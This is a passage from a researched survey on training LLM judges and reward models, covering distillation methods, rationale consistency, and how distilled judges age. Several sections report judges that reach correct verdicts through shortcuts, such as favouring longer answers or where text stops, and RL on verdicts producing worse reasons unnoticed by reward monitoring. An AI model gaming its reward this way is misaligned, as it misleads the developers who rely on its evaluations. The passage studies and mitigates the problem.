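Work from 2026 avoids the choice by having the student write and the teacher comment. In on-policy distillation, the student writes a judgment, and the teacher works out how likely it would have been to write each token at that point. The training signal for token *j*ₜ is:

*a*ₜ = log *q*(*j*ₜ) − log *p*(*j*ₜ)

Here *q* is the teacher's probability and *p* the student's. In the coat example, suppose the student writes "20% off £50 leaves" and then "£30". If the student gave "£30" a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gave it 0.05, the signal is −2.3, and training makes the mistake less likely. The teacher's correction applies to the incorrect token itself, in a sentence the student wrote, whereas RL would have spread one reward over the whole judgment.

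*RM-OPD* (Su, Pan and colleagues, 2026) used this to combine several skills in one judge. Training on one subject could make a judge worse at another. RL on maths pairs raised a 7B judge's maths score on RewardBench from 86.6 to 96.4 but lowered its safety score from 71.9 to 68.9. The researchers therefore trained three copies of the model by RL, one each for maths, code and safety, and used them as teachers for a fourth copy. Each teacher marked only judgments in its own subject.

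Judgments vary in length between subjects, so the researchers reweighted the loss to stop the subject with the longest judgments from dominating. They could also show the teacher a list of criteria that the student never saw, such as checking a safety answer for needless refusal, so that the student would learn to apply the criteria unprompted. Across eight benchmarks and two base models, the combined judge's average score was 4.6% to 5.6% higher, in relative terms, than the score of a judge trained by RL on all three subjects at once. The teachers' advantage was specialisation rather than size, as they were no larger than the student, so the result doesn't show how much a much stronger model would add.

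The teacher can even be the student with extra information. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* uses preference data in which annotators explained their choice in a sentence or two. One copy of the model reads the explanation and acts as the teacher, while the other copy, the student, judges without it. In one example, an annotator had called an answer "difficult to read". When naming the first criterion, the student spread its probability over several options, while the teacher put almost all of its probability on "Readability".

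Tokens that name a criterion, like that one, made up 0.4% of the text in a sample of judgments but 11.1% of the total difference between teacher and student. The researchers worried that the student would memorise particular words where the explanation made the teacher more certain, so they left those positions out of the loss, which improved results on unfamiliar data. They kept the positions where the explanation made the teacher less certain. In a judgment of a story, for instance, the student strongly favoured "Originality", but the explanation led the teacher to give more probability to alternatives such as "Correctness" and "Fidelity".

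The resulting judges beat judges trained with RL on verdicts by 2 to 9 points on subjective categories, but the two methods were close on objective ones such as maths and code. This may be because the criterion in maths is known to be correctness, so the correct verdict is enough to show whether the judge applied it well. In chat, the correct verdict doesn't show which criterion the judge should have used, but a human explanation can.

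### Reconstructing the reasoning behind human labels

Most human ratings come with no explanation. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Through the Judge's Eyes*, tried to fill in the missing reasoning for ratings of stories, student essays, news summaries, translations and chatbot answers. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b each rated every item 16 times using the human raters' instructions, and the researchers kept the first attempt that matched the human rating. They then used these traces to fine-tune an 8B model that DeepSeek had already trained to reason, with a separate version for each task.

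They measured agreement with people using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings match exactly and 0 when they are unrelated. Averaged over eight tasks, the model scored 0.197 before training, 0.281 after training on DeepSeek-R1's traces, and 0.280 after training on gpt-oss-120b's. A model trained on the ratings alone scored 0.191, slightly worse than no training. Label-only training did succeed in the conceptual-reasoning project, but the comparison may not be fair, because the ratings-only model seems to have learned all the tasks together. Its starting model also relied on reasoning before it answered, and training it to skip that step may also have hurt its performance.

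Performance fell sharply on one task, rating how engaging a story is, where tau dropped from 0.275 to 0.048 with DeepSeek-R1's traces. Zhang and colleagues suspect a shortage of good examples. The filter could also be at fault, because a model with 16 attempts on a five-point scale can easily match a person's score by chance. Engagement is a personal judgment, so many of the surviving traces may give the model's plausible reasons for a lucky guess rather than the person's actual reasons.

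Zhang and colleagues also used the traces without training a model. They had an LLM summarise them into clearer rating instructions, which they gave to four large models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. When the instructions came from DeepSeek-R1's traces, average agreement with people rose from 0.316 to 0.361, well above that of the fine-tuned 8B judges. It rose even on story engagement, from 0.303 to 0.380. For someone who can afford to run a large judge, using the traces to improve its instructions may be better than using them to train a student.

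### Which teachers are available

The strongest models are often poor sources of traces because their developers don't show the full reasoning. Zhang and colleagues chose DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b because both show all of it, while GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave users only a short summary. OpenAI and Anthropic also restrict the use of their models' outputs to develop competing models, which can rule out training a judge on them even when the visible text is good enough.

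One workaround is to tell a closed model the answer and then ask it for an explanation, as the RM-R1 team did with o3 and Claude. Zhang and colleagues tested such explanations as a source for their rating instructions. They removed every mention of the rating from each explanation and kept it only if another LLM could still work out the rating from the rest. This check is stricter than ordinary verdict filtering and requires an extra LLM call. On story engagement, agreement with people was 0.330 using the explanations, 0.380 using full reasoning, and 0.303 using the original instructions. On the correctness of chatbot answers, items were ranked about as well using the explanations as using full reasoning (0.376 against 0.370), but the average squared error of the ratings was larger (2.28 against 1.72). They didn't fine-tune a judge on the explanations.

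Open-weight teachers avoid these problems, and many recent projects use them, including CompassJudger-2 with Qwen2.5-72B and the contract study with Gemma-4-31B. The form of on-policy distillation that Su and colleagues use practically requires an open-weight teacher, because the teacher has to give a probability for every token of a text it didn't write and use the same tokenizer as the student.

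## Can a judge give the right verdict for the wrong reasons?

Verdict filtering keeps traces that end in the right verdict, whether a teacher or the student wrote them, including any in which the judge reached that verdict by luck. In the coat example, the filter would keep a trace in which the judge preferred Answer B because it was shorter.

### How many unsound traces get through

Suppose a teacher reasons soundly on a share *s* of the items and always reaches the right verdict on those. On the rest it guesses, and each guess has a chance *g* of passing the filter. The unsound share of the traces that survive is then:

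*u* = (1 − *s*)*g* / [*s* + (1 − *s*)*g*]

With two possible verdicts, *g* is ½. If the teacher reasons soundly on 60% of items, the filter keeps 80% of the traces, and a quarter of those are unsound. The table keeps *s* at 60% and changes the filter:

| Filter | Chance that a guess passes | Items kept | Unsound share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, ten options | 10% | 64% | 6% |
| One attempt, two options | 50% | 80% | 25% |
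| Right in both orders, independent guesses | 25% | 70% | 14% |
| Right in both orders, always picking the longer answer | 50% | 80% | 25% |
| Up to eight attempts, two options | 99.6% | 99.8% | 40% |

Requiring the right verdict in both orders cuts the unsound share of surviving traces to one-seventh, but only if the judge's guesses in the two orders are independent. A judge that always picks the longer answer picks the same one in either order, so checking the second order removes no more traces. The 50% in that row assumes that the longer answer is better half the time, as in RISE-Judge's balanced data. If it were better 70% of the time, 32% of the surviving traces would be unsound, because more unsound traces survive when the cue predicts the labels well. Retries undo almost all of the filter's effect, returning the unsound share to 40%, its level without a filter.

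*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared this problem in maths and in pairwise judging. On a standard set of maths problems, correct answers rarely had invalid working. On answer pairs from HelpSteer3, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a flawed critique in 26.1% of the cases where its verdict was right, compared with 33.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44.2% for a distilled 7B judge. A critique counted as flawed if it didn't match the reasons people had given. That standard is debatable, but the problem is clearly not confined to weak judges. People who build maths datasets often drop multiple-choice questions or rewrite them without the options, but a comparison of two answers can't be rewritten that way.

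### Comparing a judge's reasons with people's

Detecting a lucky verdict requires a standard to check the judge's reasons against. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used the explanations that HelpSteer3's annotators wrote alongside their preferences. GPT-5 split the explanations for 1,000 response pairs into separate points, such as "Response A exceeds the character limit", and discarded vague ones, such as "Response 2 is better". This left three to seven points per pair.

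The judge being tested lists its five main reasons before its verdict. Another LLM then compares the two lists and scores each match from 0 to 1. Each of the judge's reasons can match only one human point, so one broad reason can't earn credit several times. The resulting measure is called rationale consistency:

RC = (1/*N*) Σ *S*ₖ / *n*ₖ

Here *N* is the number of pairs, *S*ₖ is the highest total match score for pair *k*, and *n*ₖ is the number of human points for that pair. A score of 1 means the judge gave every reason the annotators gave.

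In one example, a user wanted adverts for a game called Tips, about playing in advance to relieve stress, with a limit of 100, which the annotators read as 100 characters. They preferred Answer B, noting that Answer A never named the game, used hashtags and went over the limit, while B left out the idea of playing in advance. Two OpenAI models, o3 and o3-mini, also preferred B. o3 made all of the annotators' four points except the one about hashtags. o3-mini made none of them. It praised B for its emoji, its clearly labelled options and a heading that read "Under 100 Characters", without checking whether the adverts were that short.

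Both models chose the correct verdict for this pair, so they score the same on accuracy. Their accuracy was also similar across the whole test, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. The best of the 19 models reached a rationale consistency of only about 0.4.

Wang and colleagues call this fault "deceptive alignment", a term that usually describes a model that behaves well during training to hide its own goals. Here, o3-mini had no intent to deceive. It gave its poor reasons openly, but a test that checked only verdicts missed them.

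### What training on verdicts does to the reasons

If RL rewards only the verdict, a judge loses nothing by replacing a careful check with a shortcut that works equally often. To prevent this, Wang and colleagues multiplied two rewards:

*R* = *R*(reasons) × *R*(verdict)

The verdict reward is 1 or 0, so good reasons get no reward if the verdict is wrong. The reward for reasons is average precision, a search-engine metric that gives more credit to matches near the top of a list. Suppose a judge gives five reasons, and three of them each match a different one of the four human points. If those three come first, the reward is (1 + 1 + 1)/4 = 0.75. If they come last, it is (⅓ + ²⁄₄ + ³⁄₅)/4 ≈ 0.36. To get a high reward, the judge therefore has to find the important faults and list them before the trivial ones.

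| Training | Consistency, HelpSteer3 | Consistency, creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.251 | 0.239 |
| Reward for verdicts | 0.211 | 0.168 |
| Reward for verdicts and reasons | 0.372 | 0.253 |

Training on verdicts alone made the reasons worse. The share of reasons that praised one answer without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%, and vague claims became more common. With the combined reward, one-sided praise almost disappeared. The two versions earned nearly identical verdict rewards throughout training, so a developer watching only that reward would not have noticed the difference.

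The combined reward also produced more accurate judges on other benchmarks:

| Model | Reward | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Verdicts | 83.6 | 70.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | Verdicts and reasons | 86.7 | 79.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Verdicts | 84.9 | 75.7 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Verdicts and reasons | 87.1 | 82.0 |

Part of this gain may come from fewer tied scores. A graded score for reasons distinguishes between judgments that all reach the right verdict, so the judge gets a training signal from more of its data. But rewarding the reasons alone failed because the model began to give verdicts that contradicted its reasoning.

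*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar decline using a stricter pass-or-fail test. Its grader looked for the decisive difference between the two answers and rejected any trace that missed it. Before training, Qwen3-14B was right on 74.1% of HelpSteer3 pairs, but 40.0% of those right verdicts came with the wrong reasons. RL on verdicts raised accuracy to 75.5% and the wrong-reason share to 46.9%, so the share of all pairs with both a right verdict and the right reasons fell from 44.5% to 40.1%. When the judge earned a reward only for getting both right, that share rose to 54.0% and accuracy to 76.3%. Qwen3-8B didn't show the same decline. RL on verdicts left its accuracy on the same test unchanged and slightly lowered its wrong-reason share, from 45.8% to 44.6%.

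### STEP-GRM: checking one criterion at a time

Comparing whole lists of reasons shows which points a judge missed, but not whether it chose irrelevant criteria or misjudged the answers on good ones. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, trained a judge called STEP-GRM with separate signals for choosing criteria and for judging the answers on them. The judge first writes its own list of criteria. It then marks which answer is better on each criterion, or marks a tie, and gives its overall verdict.

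To improve its choice of criteria, the judge was trained by self-distillation, with a reference list of criteria in place of an annotator's comment. The judge wrote its evaluation without the list, then recomputed the probability of each token with the list in its prompt. Training mainly reinforced the tokens that the list made more likely.

To improve the individual judgments, they trained a second model, a checker with 4 billion parameters, to compare two answers on a single criterion. The checker can't see the judge's other criteria or its overall verdict, so it can't simply agree with the winner. The reward is:

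*R* = *R*(verdict) + *R*(criteria) + 0.2 *R*(format)

*R*(criteria) is the share of individual judgments on which the judge and the checker agree. Suppose a judge decides on A and then marks all four of its criteria in A's favour. If the checker agrees on two, calls one a tie and gives the other to B, *R*(criteria) is 0.5, even if A is the right verdict. Because the rewards are added rather than multiplied, individual judgments that match the checker's still earn something when the overall verdict is wrong.

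The table compares the results with reference evaluations built from HelpSteer3's human comments. The middle column shows how well the judge's criteria match those in the references, and the last column shows how often its judgment was right on the matching criteria.

| Training | Verdict accuracy | Match with human criteria | Correct individual judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 72.75 | 30.18 | 58.62 |
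| SFT, then RL on verdicts | 74.93 | 27.43 | 54.28 |
| RL with the reference list added | 75.56 | 32.47 | 56.45 |
| RL with the checker added | 76.15 | 28.76 | 63.37 |
| RL with both | 76.68 | 35.25 | 65.75 |

RL on verdicts made the judge more accurate overall but worse at the separate comparisons meant to support its verdict. Adding the checker improved both the verdicts and the comparisons. As designed, the reference list mainly improved the judge's choice of criteria, and the checker mainly improved its judgments on those criteria.

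The gain in accuracy was smaller than the gain in reasoning. The 4B version averaged 79.7 across RewardBench and RM-Bench with the full method and 78.3 with RL on verdicts. The researchers trained the checker on traces from a much larger Qwen model and filtered those traces by overall verdict, so some of the individual judgments it learned from may be the kind of unsound reasoning it is meant to catch.

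Chen and colleagues also used STEP-GRM to choose preference pairs for DPO. Training on the 8B judge's pairs raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's win rate on Arena-Hard from 51.3% to 56.6%, compared with 55.1% with pairs chosen by an established reward model. They didn't run the same test with a judge trained only on verdicts, so the result doesn't show that sounder reasoning caused the improvement.

### Comparing traces that reach the same verdict

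*Judging the Justification* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2026) grades traces without using human explanations. Its method, DeCert, breaks a trace into separate claims and scores it on whether the claims are true and follow from one another, whether they cover the important differences between the answers, and whether together they are enough to support the verdict.

A claim is only as reliable as the weakest claim it depends on. If a judge's reasoning in the coat example includes the false claim that the first discount leaves £30, any conclusions based on that figure are unreliable too, even if they follow logically from it. The overall grade is the geometric mean of the three scores, so two high scores can't make up for a very low one. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.43, compared with 0.63 for an ordinary average.

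Sun and colleagues collected three judgments from GPT-4o and five from Qwen3-8B for each item. When some verdicts were wrong, they paired a correct judgment with an incorrect one for DPO, as earlier methods do. When all eight were right, they paired the highest-graded trace with the lowest-graded one, provided the gap was large enough. About 3,000 of the 8,000 pairs came from items with eight correct verdicts.

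Adding these same-verdict pairs to training on verdicts raised consistent accuracy from 46.7% to 52.9% on RM-Bench and from 39.1% to 42.6% on JudgeBench. The pairs also added training data, so the grades may not account for the whole gain. On HelpSteer3, the full method, with SFT before DPO, raised Llama 3.1 8B's consistent accuracy from 45.2% to 60.0% without training on swapped copies of the pairs. Position may sway a judge less when its traces are grounded in what each answer contains.

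The researchers also tested whether the traces responded to evidence. They edited one answer in each of 1,000 pairs to change an important fact about it, then had the judge evaluate the pair again. Before training, Llama updated its assessment of that point in 64.5% of cases, and 34.0% of its traces repeated a claim that was no longer true. After training, it updated its assessment in 88.9% of cases, and 11.1% of its traces repeated an outdated claim. The trained judge's traces therefore follow the evidence more closely, but as Sun and colleagues acknowledge, this doesn't prove that the reasons in a trace produced the verdict.

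### When better answers come with worse reasoning

Distillation can make a model's answers more accurate but its reasoning worse, according to an audit of medical question answering. In *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on reasoning written by DeepSeek-V3.2 for medical exam questions, keeping only traces that ended in the correct option. Another model, Kimi-K2.6, then checked Qwen3-8B's reasoning step by step.

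| | Accuracy (majority of 64 attempts) | Steps with a factual error |
|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 74.7% | 30.6% |
| Student after training | 84.1% | 50.3% |

Only 17.3% of the steps in the teacher's traces had an error, so the student wasn't just copying the teacher's mistakes. Two clinicians checked a sample of 450 steps without knowing which model had written each one, and both found an increase of about 13 points.

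Filtering by answer wouldn't solve this. Among the 784 questions that the student answered correctly both before and after training, the share of steps with an error rose from 22.1% to 37.5%. On one of these questions, the trained student chose the right option but confused a kidney's inability to dilute urine with an inability to concentrate it.

Jiang and colleagues attribute this to the very different amounts of knowledge that an answer and its reasoning require. For 123 of the 159 questions that the majority vote newly got right, the correct option had already been the student's second most common choice, so a small shift in votes was enough to fix them. The reasoning contains many separate medical claims, and the student had learned to write like an expert without having the knowledge to get each claim right.

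However, errors didn't increase on a set of school science questions, where the explanations are short and closely tied to the answer. Errors fell for Mistral-7B, a weaker student with much more to learn from the teacher. These students were answering questions rather than judging, but distilled judges learn from the same form of data, a reasoning trace with a short label, which leaves most of the trace unchecked.

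The teacher had written 4.3% of the traces after seeing the correct option, because it couldn't otherwise produce enough correct ones. In a test on 500 questions, removing these traces reduced the increase in errors from 16.0 to 11.8 points. This matters for judge distillation because Con-J's hinted judgments and the explanations used to train RM-R1 came from the same kind of prompt.

*Auditing Failure Attribution* shows that a cue can give away the answer even when a judge has many options. Its judges had to find the faulty step among 30, so a random guess would almost never pass a verdict filter. But the people who built the dataset had inserted each error, and the AI agent's reasoning was missing from every later step. In 310 of the 311 records, the faulty step was the last one with any reasoning, so a rule that picked that step scored 99.7% without using what the reasoning said.

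The fine-tuned judges depended on this pattern, so their accuracy collapsed when the researchers filled the empty steps with plausible reasoning. GPT-4.1, which had no such training, lost only 4 points, and Claude Sonnet 5 lost 9. But GPT-4.1 had scored only 58.8% on the original records, so a leaderboard would have ranked it far below the fine-tuned judges, which had mostly learned where the text stopped. The fine-tuned judges wrote no reasons that a reader could inspect, so the researchers could find the problem only by changing the input.

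### Are people's reasons the right standard?

A judge can have a good reason that no annotator wrote down. The checklists in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* are also narrower than what the annotators wrote, because GPT-5 had instructions to keep only faults. A judge that correctly names a strength of the better answer may therefore get no credit for it. A score of 0.4 means that the judge missed, or only partly made, many of the annotators' points, not that 60% of its reasons are bad.

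Lai and colleagues accept that several lines of reasoning can be valid, but argue that this matters little in practice because strong models rarely fail their test. For example, GPT-5 in thinking mode gave the wrong reasons for only 11.7% of its right verdicts on HelpSteer3. The argument is partly circular because Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference reasons and graded the traces, and it also had the lowest failure rate of any model, at 5.6% on HelpSteer3 and under 2% on the other two test sets. For those two sets, it wrote the reference reasons to fit a verdict it had already been shown.

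The LLM used to compare reasons may also make mistakes. Wang and colleagues repeated their scoring with a different model and got almost the same results (R² = 0.983). Lai and colleagues compared Gemini's decisions with people's on 53 traces and found close agreement (F1 = 0.90). These checks suggest that LLMs can match reasons reliably once the list of reasons is fixed, but the results still depend on how the list is made and what counts as a match. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on HelpSteer3, the share of right verdicts with wrong reasons was 12.4% in *R-Align* and 26.1% in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*. Such figures are better for comparing judges within one study than for estimating how often a judge's reasons are actually wrong.

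Dropping the human reasons also has a drawback, because models can grade critiques less accurately without them. In a test on 49 critiques that the researchers had labelled by hand, Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 73% of the time when it graded a critique directly and 92% when it compared the critique's main points with a person's. For the smaller GPT-5-mini, the figures were 49% and 86%. The sample is small, but the gap is a reason for caution about methods such as DeCert, which rely on models to decide what a good reason is. Still, DeCert's training used no human explanations and raised the judge's score for matching human checklists from 0.206 to 0.262, so the models' standard for good reasons must overlap somewhat with the human one.

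Neither objection applies to JudgeBench, because its labels come from known answers and no model has to compare reasons. There, rewarding reasons along with verdicts raised the 30B judge's score by 6 points and the 14B judge's by 9. Judges that learned to give the annotators' explanations also became better at telling right answers from wrong ones, even though those explanations may be an incomplete list of valid reasons.

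## Does a distilled judge stay accurate on new questions and newer models?

A judge that has learned a shortcut can do well on answers like those it trained on and badly on others. PandaLM, JudgeLM, Auto-J and Prometheus had all come close to GPT-4 or beaten it, but mostly on test sets built the same way as their training data. Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024) tested each judge on the others' test sets in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*. The first four columns show percentage agreement with the labels, and the last shows correlation with the reference scores.

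| Judge | JudgeLM's test | PandaLM's test | Auto-J's test | MT-Bench | Prometheus's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM 7B | 82.4 | 68.2 | 45.3 | 48.7 | 0.40 |
| PandaLM 7B | 66.4 | 69.0 | 40.0 | 55.2 | 0.42 |
| Auto-J 13B | 77.8 | 72.2 | 53.6 | 51.7 | 0.61 |
| Prometheus 13B | 24.6 | 29.0 | 16.2 | 53.2 | 0.86 |
| GPT-4 | 84.2 | 75.8 | 56.9 | 66.9 | 0.74 |

The three judges trained on pairs of answers did fairly well on each other's test pairs, and Auto-J did better than PandaLM on PandaLM's own test. The worst failures came when the test format differed from the training format. Prometheus was trained to score one answer at a time. On JudgeLM's pairs, it got 24.6% when it judged both answers together and 54.2% when it scored each separately and the researchers compared the scores. All four judges were trained on single-turn questions and did much worse than GPT-4 on MT-Bench's two-turn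 conversations.

The four judges were also easy to mislead. On LLMBar's adversarial items, they got between 17% and 47% right, depending on the judge and the type of item, while GPT-4 got between 64% and 77%. Changing the prompt hardly helped. When the researchers asked JudgeLM and PandaLM to reason before giving a verdict, both kept their old output format.

Huang and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning had turned each judge into a "task-specific classifier". To test this, they trained DeBERTa, a classifier one-twentieth the size of a 7B model, on JudgeLM's data. It scored 81.3%, against 82.4% for a 7B model they had trained to write its judgments, and the two agreed with each other much more than either agreed with GPT-4. As a remedy, they sent GPT-4 the half of the items on which JudgeLM was least confident, which raised JudgeLM's average over four tests from 69.7 to 77.5, close to the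 78.9 GPT-4 reached alone.

Later judges start from stronger models and train on more varied data, often with DPO or RL. Their accuracy no longer collapses outside their own tests, but their gains are still uneven across benchmarks. *JudgePanel* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 7B version of CompassJudger-2 beat its starting model by 10.3 points on RewardBench but by only 5.7 on JudgeBench. In the same comparison, Skywork-Critic-70B, another trained judge, scored 90.5 on RewardBench and 65.8 on JudgeBench, while a general reasoning model of the same size with no judge training scored 89.9 and 67.1.

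### Testing judges on stronger models' answers

A benchmark score is also weak evidence of how well a judge will evaluate answers from models released after its training. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured this by training judges on weaker models' answers and testing them on stronger models' answers.

The researchers used two sets of questions with known answers: DeepScaleR, which has 40,000 olympiad-style maths problems, and MMLU-Pro, which has 12,000 multiple-choice questions on subjects from law to physics. Nine models answered each question 20 times. On the maths problems, four models were right 17% to 26% of the time and the other five 42% to 50%, so the researchers called the groups weak and strong. The same split appeared on MMLU-Pro. Strength is only a rough proxy for age here. Ministral-8B, which is in the weak group, came out in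 October 2024, a month after Qwen2.5-7B, which is in the strong group.

As in JudgeBench, each pair combined a right and a wrong answer from the same model. The weak and strong sets covered the same questions. GPT-4o wrote several judgments of each pair, and the researchers kept only pairs with both a correct and an incorrect judgment. They trained Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-8B and Mistral-24B with SFT, DPO, or both losses together, leaving out any answers the student had written.

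A(weak → strong) is the consistent accuracy of a judge trained on weak models' answers and tested on strong models' answers. The table gives the range of each measure, in points, across all students and recipes. The MMLU-Pro tests did not include Llama.

| Measure | Formula | Maths | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future-proofing | A(weak → strong) − A(weak → weak) | −6.2 to −0.9 | −1.8 to −0.1 |
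| Refresh advantage | A(strong → strong) − A(weak → strong) | +0.3 to +7.6 | +1.3 to +4.4 |
| Backward compatibility | A(strong → weak) − A(weak → weak) | −3.3 to +2.1 | −0.2 to +1.4 |
| Compatibility shift | A(strong → weak) − A(strong → strong) | −3.4 to +1.9 | −2.0 to −0.4 |
| Question generalisation | A on new questions − A on training questions | −10.2 to +0.6 | −4.5 to −1.2 |

Every judge trained on weaker models' answers was less accurate on stronger models' answers. Untrained models showed almost the same drop, averaging 3.5 points on the maths problems compared with 3.6 for the trained judges. Singh and colleagues interpret the trained judges' drop as a failure to generalise, but most of it seems to come from stronger models' answers being harder to judge. A judge can therefore lose accuracy on a new model even if its training isn't out of date.

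The refresh advantage is a better measure of staleness, because it compares two judges on the same answers. These are the scores on strong models' maths answers, where random guessing would get 25%:

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Ministral-8B | Mistral-24B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.8 | 29.1 | 38.0 |
| SFT, weak answers | 41.9 | 41.9 | 46.6 |
| SFT, strong answers | 42.2 | 43.9 | 47.7 |
| DPO, weak answers | 33.9 | 54.9 | 65.4 |
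| DPO, weak answers, then strong | 37.2 | 54.8 | 66.1 |
| DPO, strong answers | 40.9 | 59.2 | 69.7 |
| SFT and DPO, weak answers | 55.3 | 53.3 | 65.2 |
| SFT and DPO, strong answers | 59.3 | 60.9 | 71.1 |

Retraining on strong answers added 1.1 points on average with SFT, 5.2 with DPO, and 5.8 with both losses. Each score has a standard error of about 1 point, so the SFT gains may be due to chance. In the paper's scores, Ministral-8B has the largest gain, 7.6 points, and there is no clear trend with judge size. The paper's text, however, attributes that gain to the 24B judge and says that larger judges benefit more from new data.

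Even a judge trained on older data scored 6 to 28 points higher than an untrained one. The training recipe and the student model also mattered more than the age of the data. The 24B judge trained with both losses on weak answers scored 65.2 on strong answers, higher than either 8B judge after retraining.

When judging weak answers, judges trained on strong answers scored only 1.1 points lower on average than judges trained on weak answers. One new judge can therefore usually replace the old one for both kinds of answer.

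The DPO row in the middle shows the results of continual training, which takes less compute than training from scratch because the old judge makes just one more pass through the data, using strong answers. The three judges gained 3.3, 0.0 and 0.7 points this way, compared with 7.0, 4.3 and 4.4 when trained from scratch. The paper interprets the small gains as a sign that retraining from scratch is hardly needed, but its raw scores suggest the opposite. Two of the three updated judges also became slightly worse on weak answers. A longer update might have worked better, since training from scratch took three passes.

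Results on MMLU-Pro were similar overall, but the effects were smaller. Singh and colleagues suggest that staleness matters less for knowledge questions than for hard maths. That may be right, but the MMLU-Pro judges also trained on 10,000 examples instead of 70,000.

### New questions

To separate the effect of new questions from that of new answers, Singh and colleagues compared the judges' results on new answers to some of the training questions with their results on questions they had never seen. The same models wrote both sets of answers.

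On the maths problems, trained judges did an average of 4.9 points worse on new questions than on questions from their training data. For untrained models the difference was only 0.3 points, so question difficulty explains little of the drop. The trained judges had probably learned some of the solutions from GPT-4o's traces, which would help them mark other answers to the same questions.

Accuracy dropped most for the most accurate judge, the 24B model trained with both losses on strong answers. It scored 81.3% on familiar questions and 71.1% on new ones, compared with about 38% on both without training, so roughly three-quarters of its gain carried over to new questions. The new questions came from the same collection of maths problems as the familiar ones, so the result doesn't show how a maths judge would do on law or chat.

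A team that always uses the same questions can train its judge on them to make it more accurate on those questions. It should still report the judge's accuracy on questions held out of training, because accuracy on the training questions will overstate how accurate the judge is on new ones.

### Why stronger models' mistakes are harder to catch

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 models judge one another's solutions without seeing the correct answers. On maths problems that every model sometimes got wrong, Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B. Qwen2.5-72B had no special training as a judge, so this result is consistent with the drop that Singh and colleagues found in their untrained models.

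Weak models often contradict themselves. In the coat example, a weak model might write that the discounts add up to 30% and then give a price of £36, and a judge could spot the contradiction without knowing the right answer. Answer A makes one mistake at the start and reasons consistently from there to £35, so a judge has to work out the price to reject it. Zhou and colleagues found that stronger models' errors are more often consistent in this way.

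Judges tend to write their own solution and compare the answer with it, which fails when their solution is wrong. When judges rejected correct solutions to hard problems, 39.1% of the rejections contained a mistake in the judge's own working. On problems of medium difficulty, models that were better at solving were also better at judging (the correlation was above 0.9). On hard maths problems, judging accuracy levelled off at about 65% however capable the judge was.

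This may explain why retraining helps by only a few points. New examples can show a judge what recent mistakes look like, but they do less to help it solve the problem. In the shelf-life study, the three students solved 23%, 26% and 42% of the maths problems themselves, and their best scores as judges were 59%, 61% and 71%, respectively.

*From Calculation to Adjudication* (2024) found that LLM judges comparing two models' maths answers favour the stronger model, and that simple features of style predict 70% to 75% of their verdicts. Such judges are often right, but they will tend to miss cases where the stronger model is wrong.

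Recent frontier models may suffer less from these problems. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured how often 16 prompted judges changed their verdict when the answers swapped places. GPT-4o-mini changed 12.7% of its verdicts on MT-Bench and 38.0% on the harder JudgeBench, but the rates for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were about two-fifths lower on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench. Giving the judge evidence to check against also helps. In *SAFE* (2026), a trained verifier that compared reasoning with evidence still improved the answers of newer models such as GPT-5.4 mini.

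### When to refresh a judge

The shelf-life study supports testing a judge whenever the models it evaluates become clearly stronger, rather than retraining it on a fixed schedule. The test needs labelled pairs from the new model, on questions the judge hasn't seen. Running the untrained starting model on the same pairs helps show whether a drop comes from a stale judge or from harder answers.

Small tests will miss the typical refresh advantage of about 4 points. If a judge is right about 60% of the time, the difference between its accuracy on 300 old pairs and on 300 new ones has a margin of error of about 8 points. With 1,200 of each, the margin is about 4 points.

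If a judge has become less accurate on newer models' answers, the evidence favours retraining from the original model with DPO, or with SFT and DPO together. A team that uses only SFT may gain more by switching to one of these methods. Training on a mix of weak and strong answers would be a natural way to cover both. Singh and colleagues didn't try this, but FARE's training pairs came from twelve different models. Adapting a judge to a new subject may take less data. Qian and colleagues raised their 14B judge's JudgeBench score from 74.5 to 77.9 using 200 to 500 labelled examples resembling each benchmark.

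The labels for updating a judge have to come from somewhere other than the judge itself. In an image-generation experiment, *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026) repeatedly retrained a judge on its own labels. Each update helped only briefly, and the judge's peak agreement with an outside panel fell from 0.50 to 0.19 over five rounds. *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) instead built pairs in which one answer should be better because of how a model produced it, for example preferring an answer assembled from solved sub-problems to one written in a single attempt. Updating a reward model on such pairs in every round worked better than leaving it frozen.

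The shelf-life results all come from questions with checkable answers and models released between June 2024 and March 2025. Models have since improved by far more than the difference in ability between the two groups tested, so a judge from that period could be further out of date than these figures suggest. Results could also differ for open-ended chat, where the labels are noisier.

When a team replaces a judge, scores from the old and new judges may not be comparable. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, found that upgrades also didn't reliably improve accuracy. Moving from Qwen3-1.7B to Qwen3-32B raised accuracy on LLMBar from 46.3% to 67.8% but lowered it slightly on PandaLM's test, from 77.9% to 76.9%. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) distinguishes a change in the average score, which is easy to correct, from a change in how the judge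 ranks answers. A team can tell which kind it has by running both judges on the same old answers before switching.

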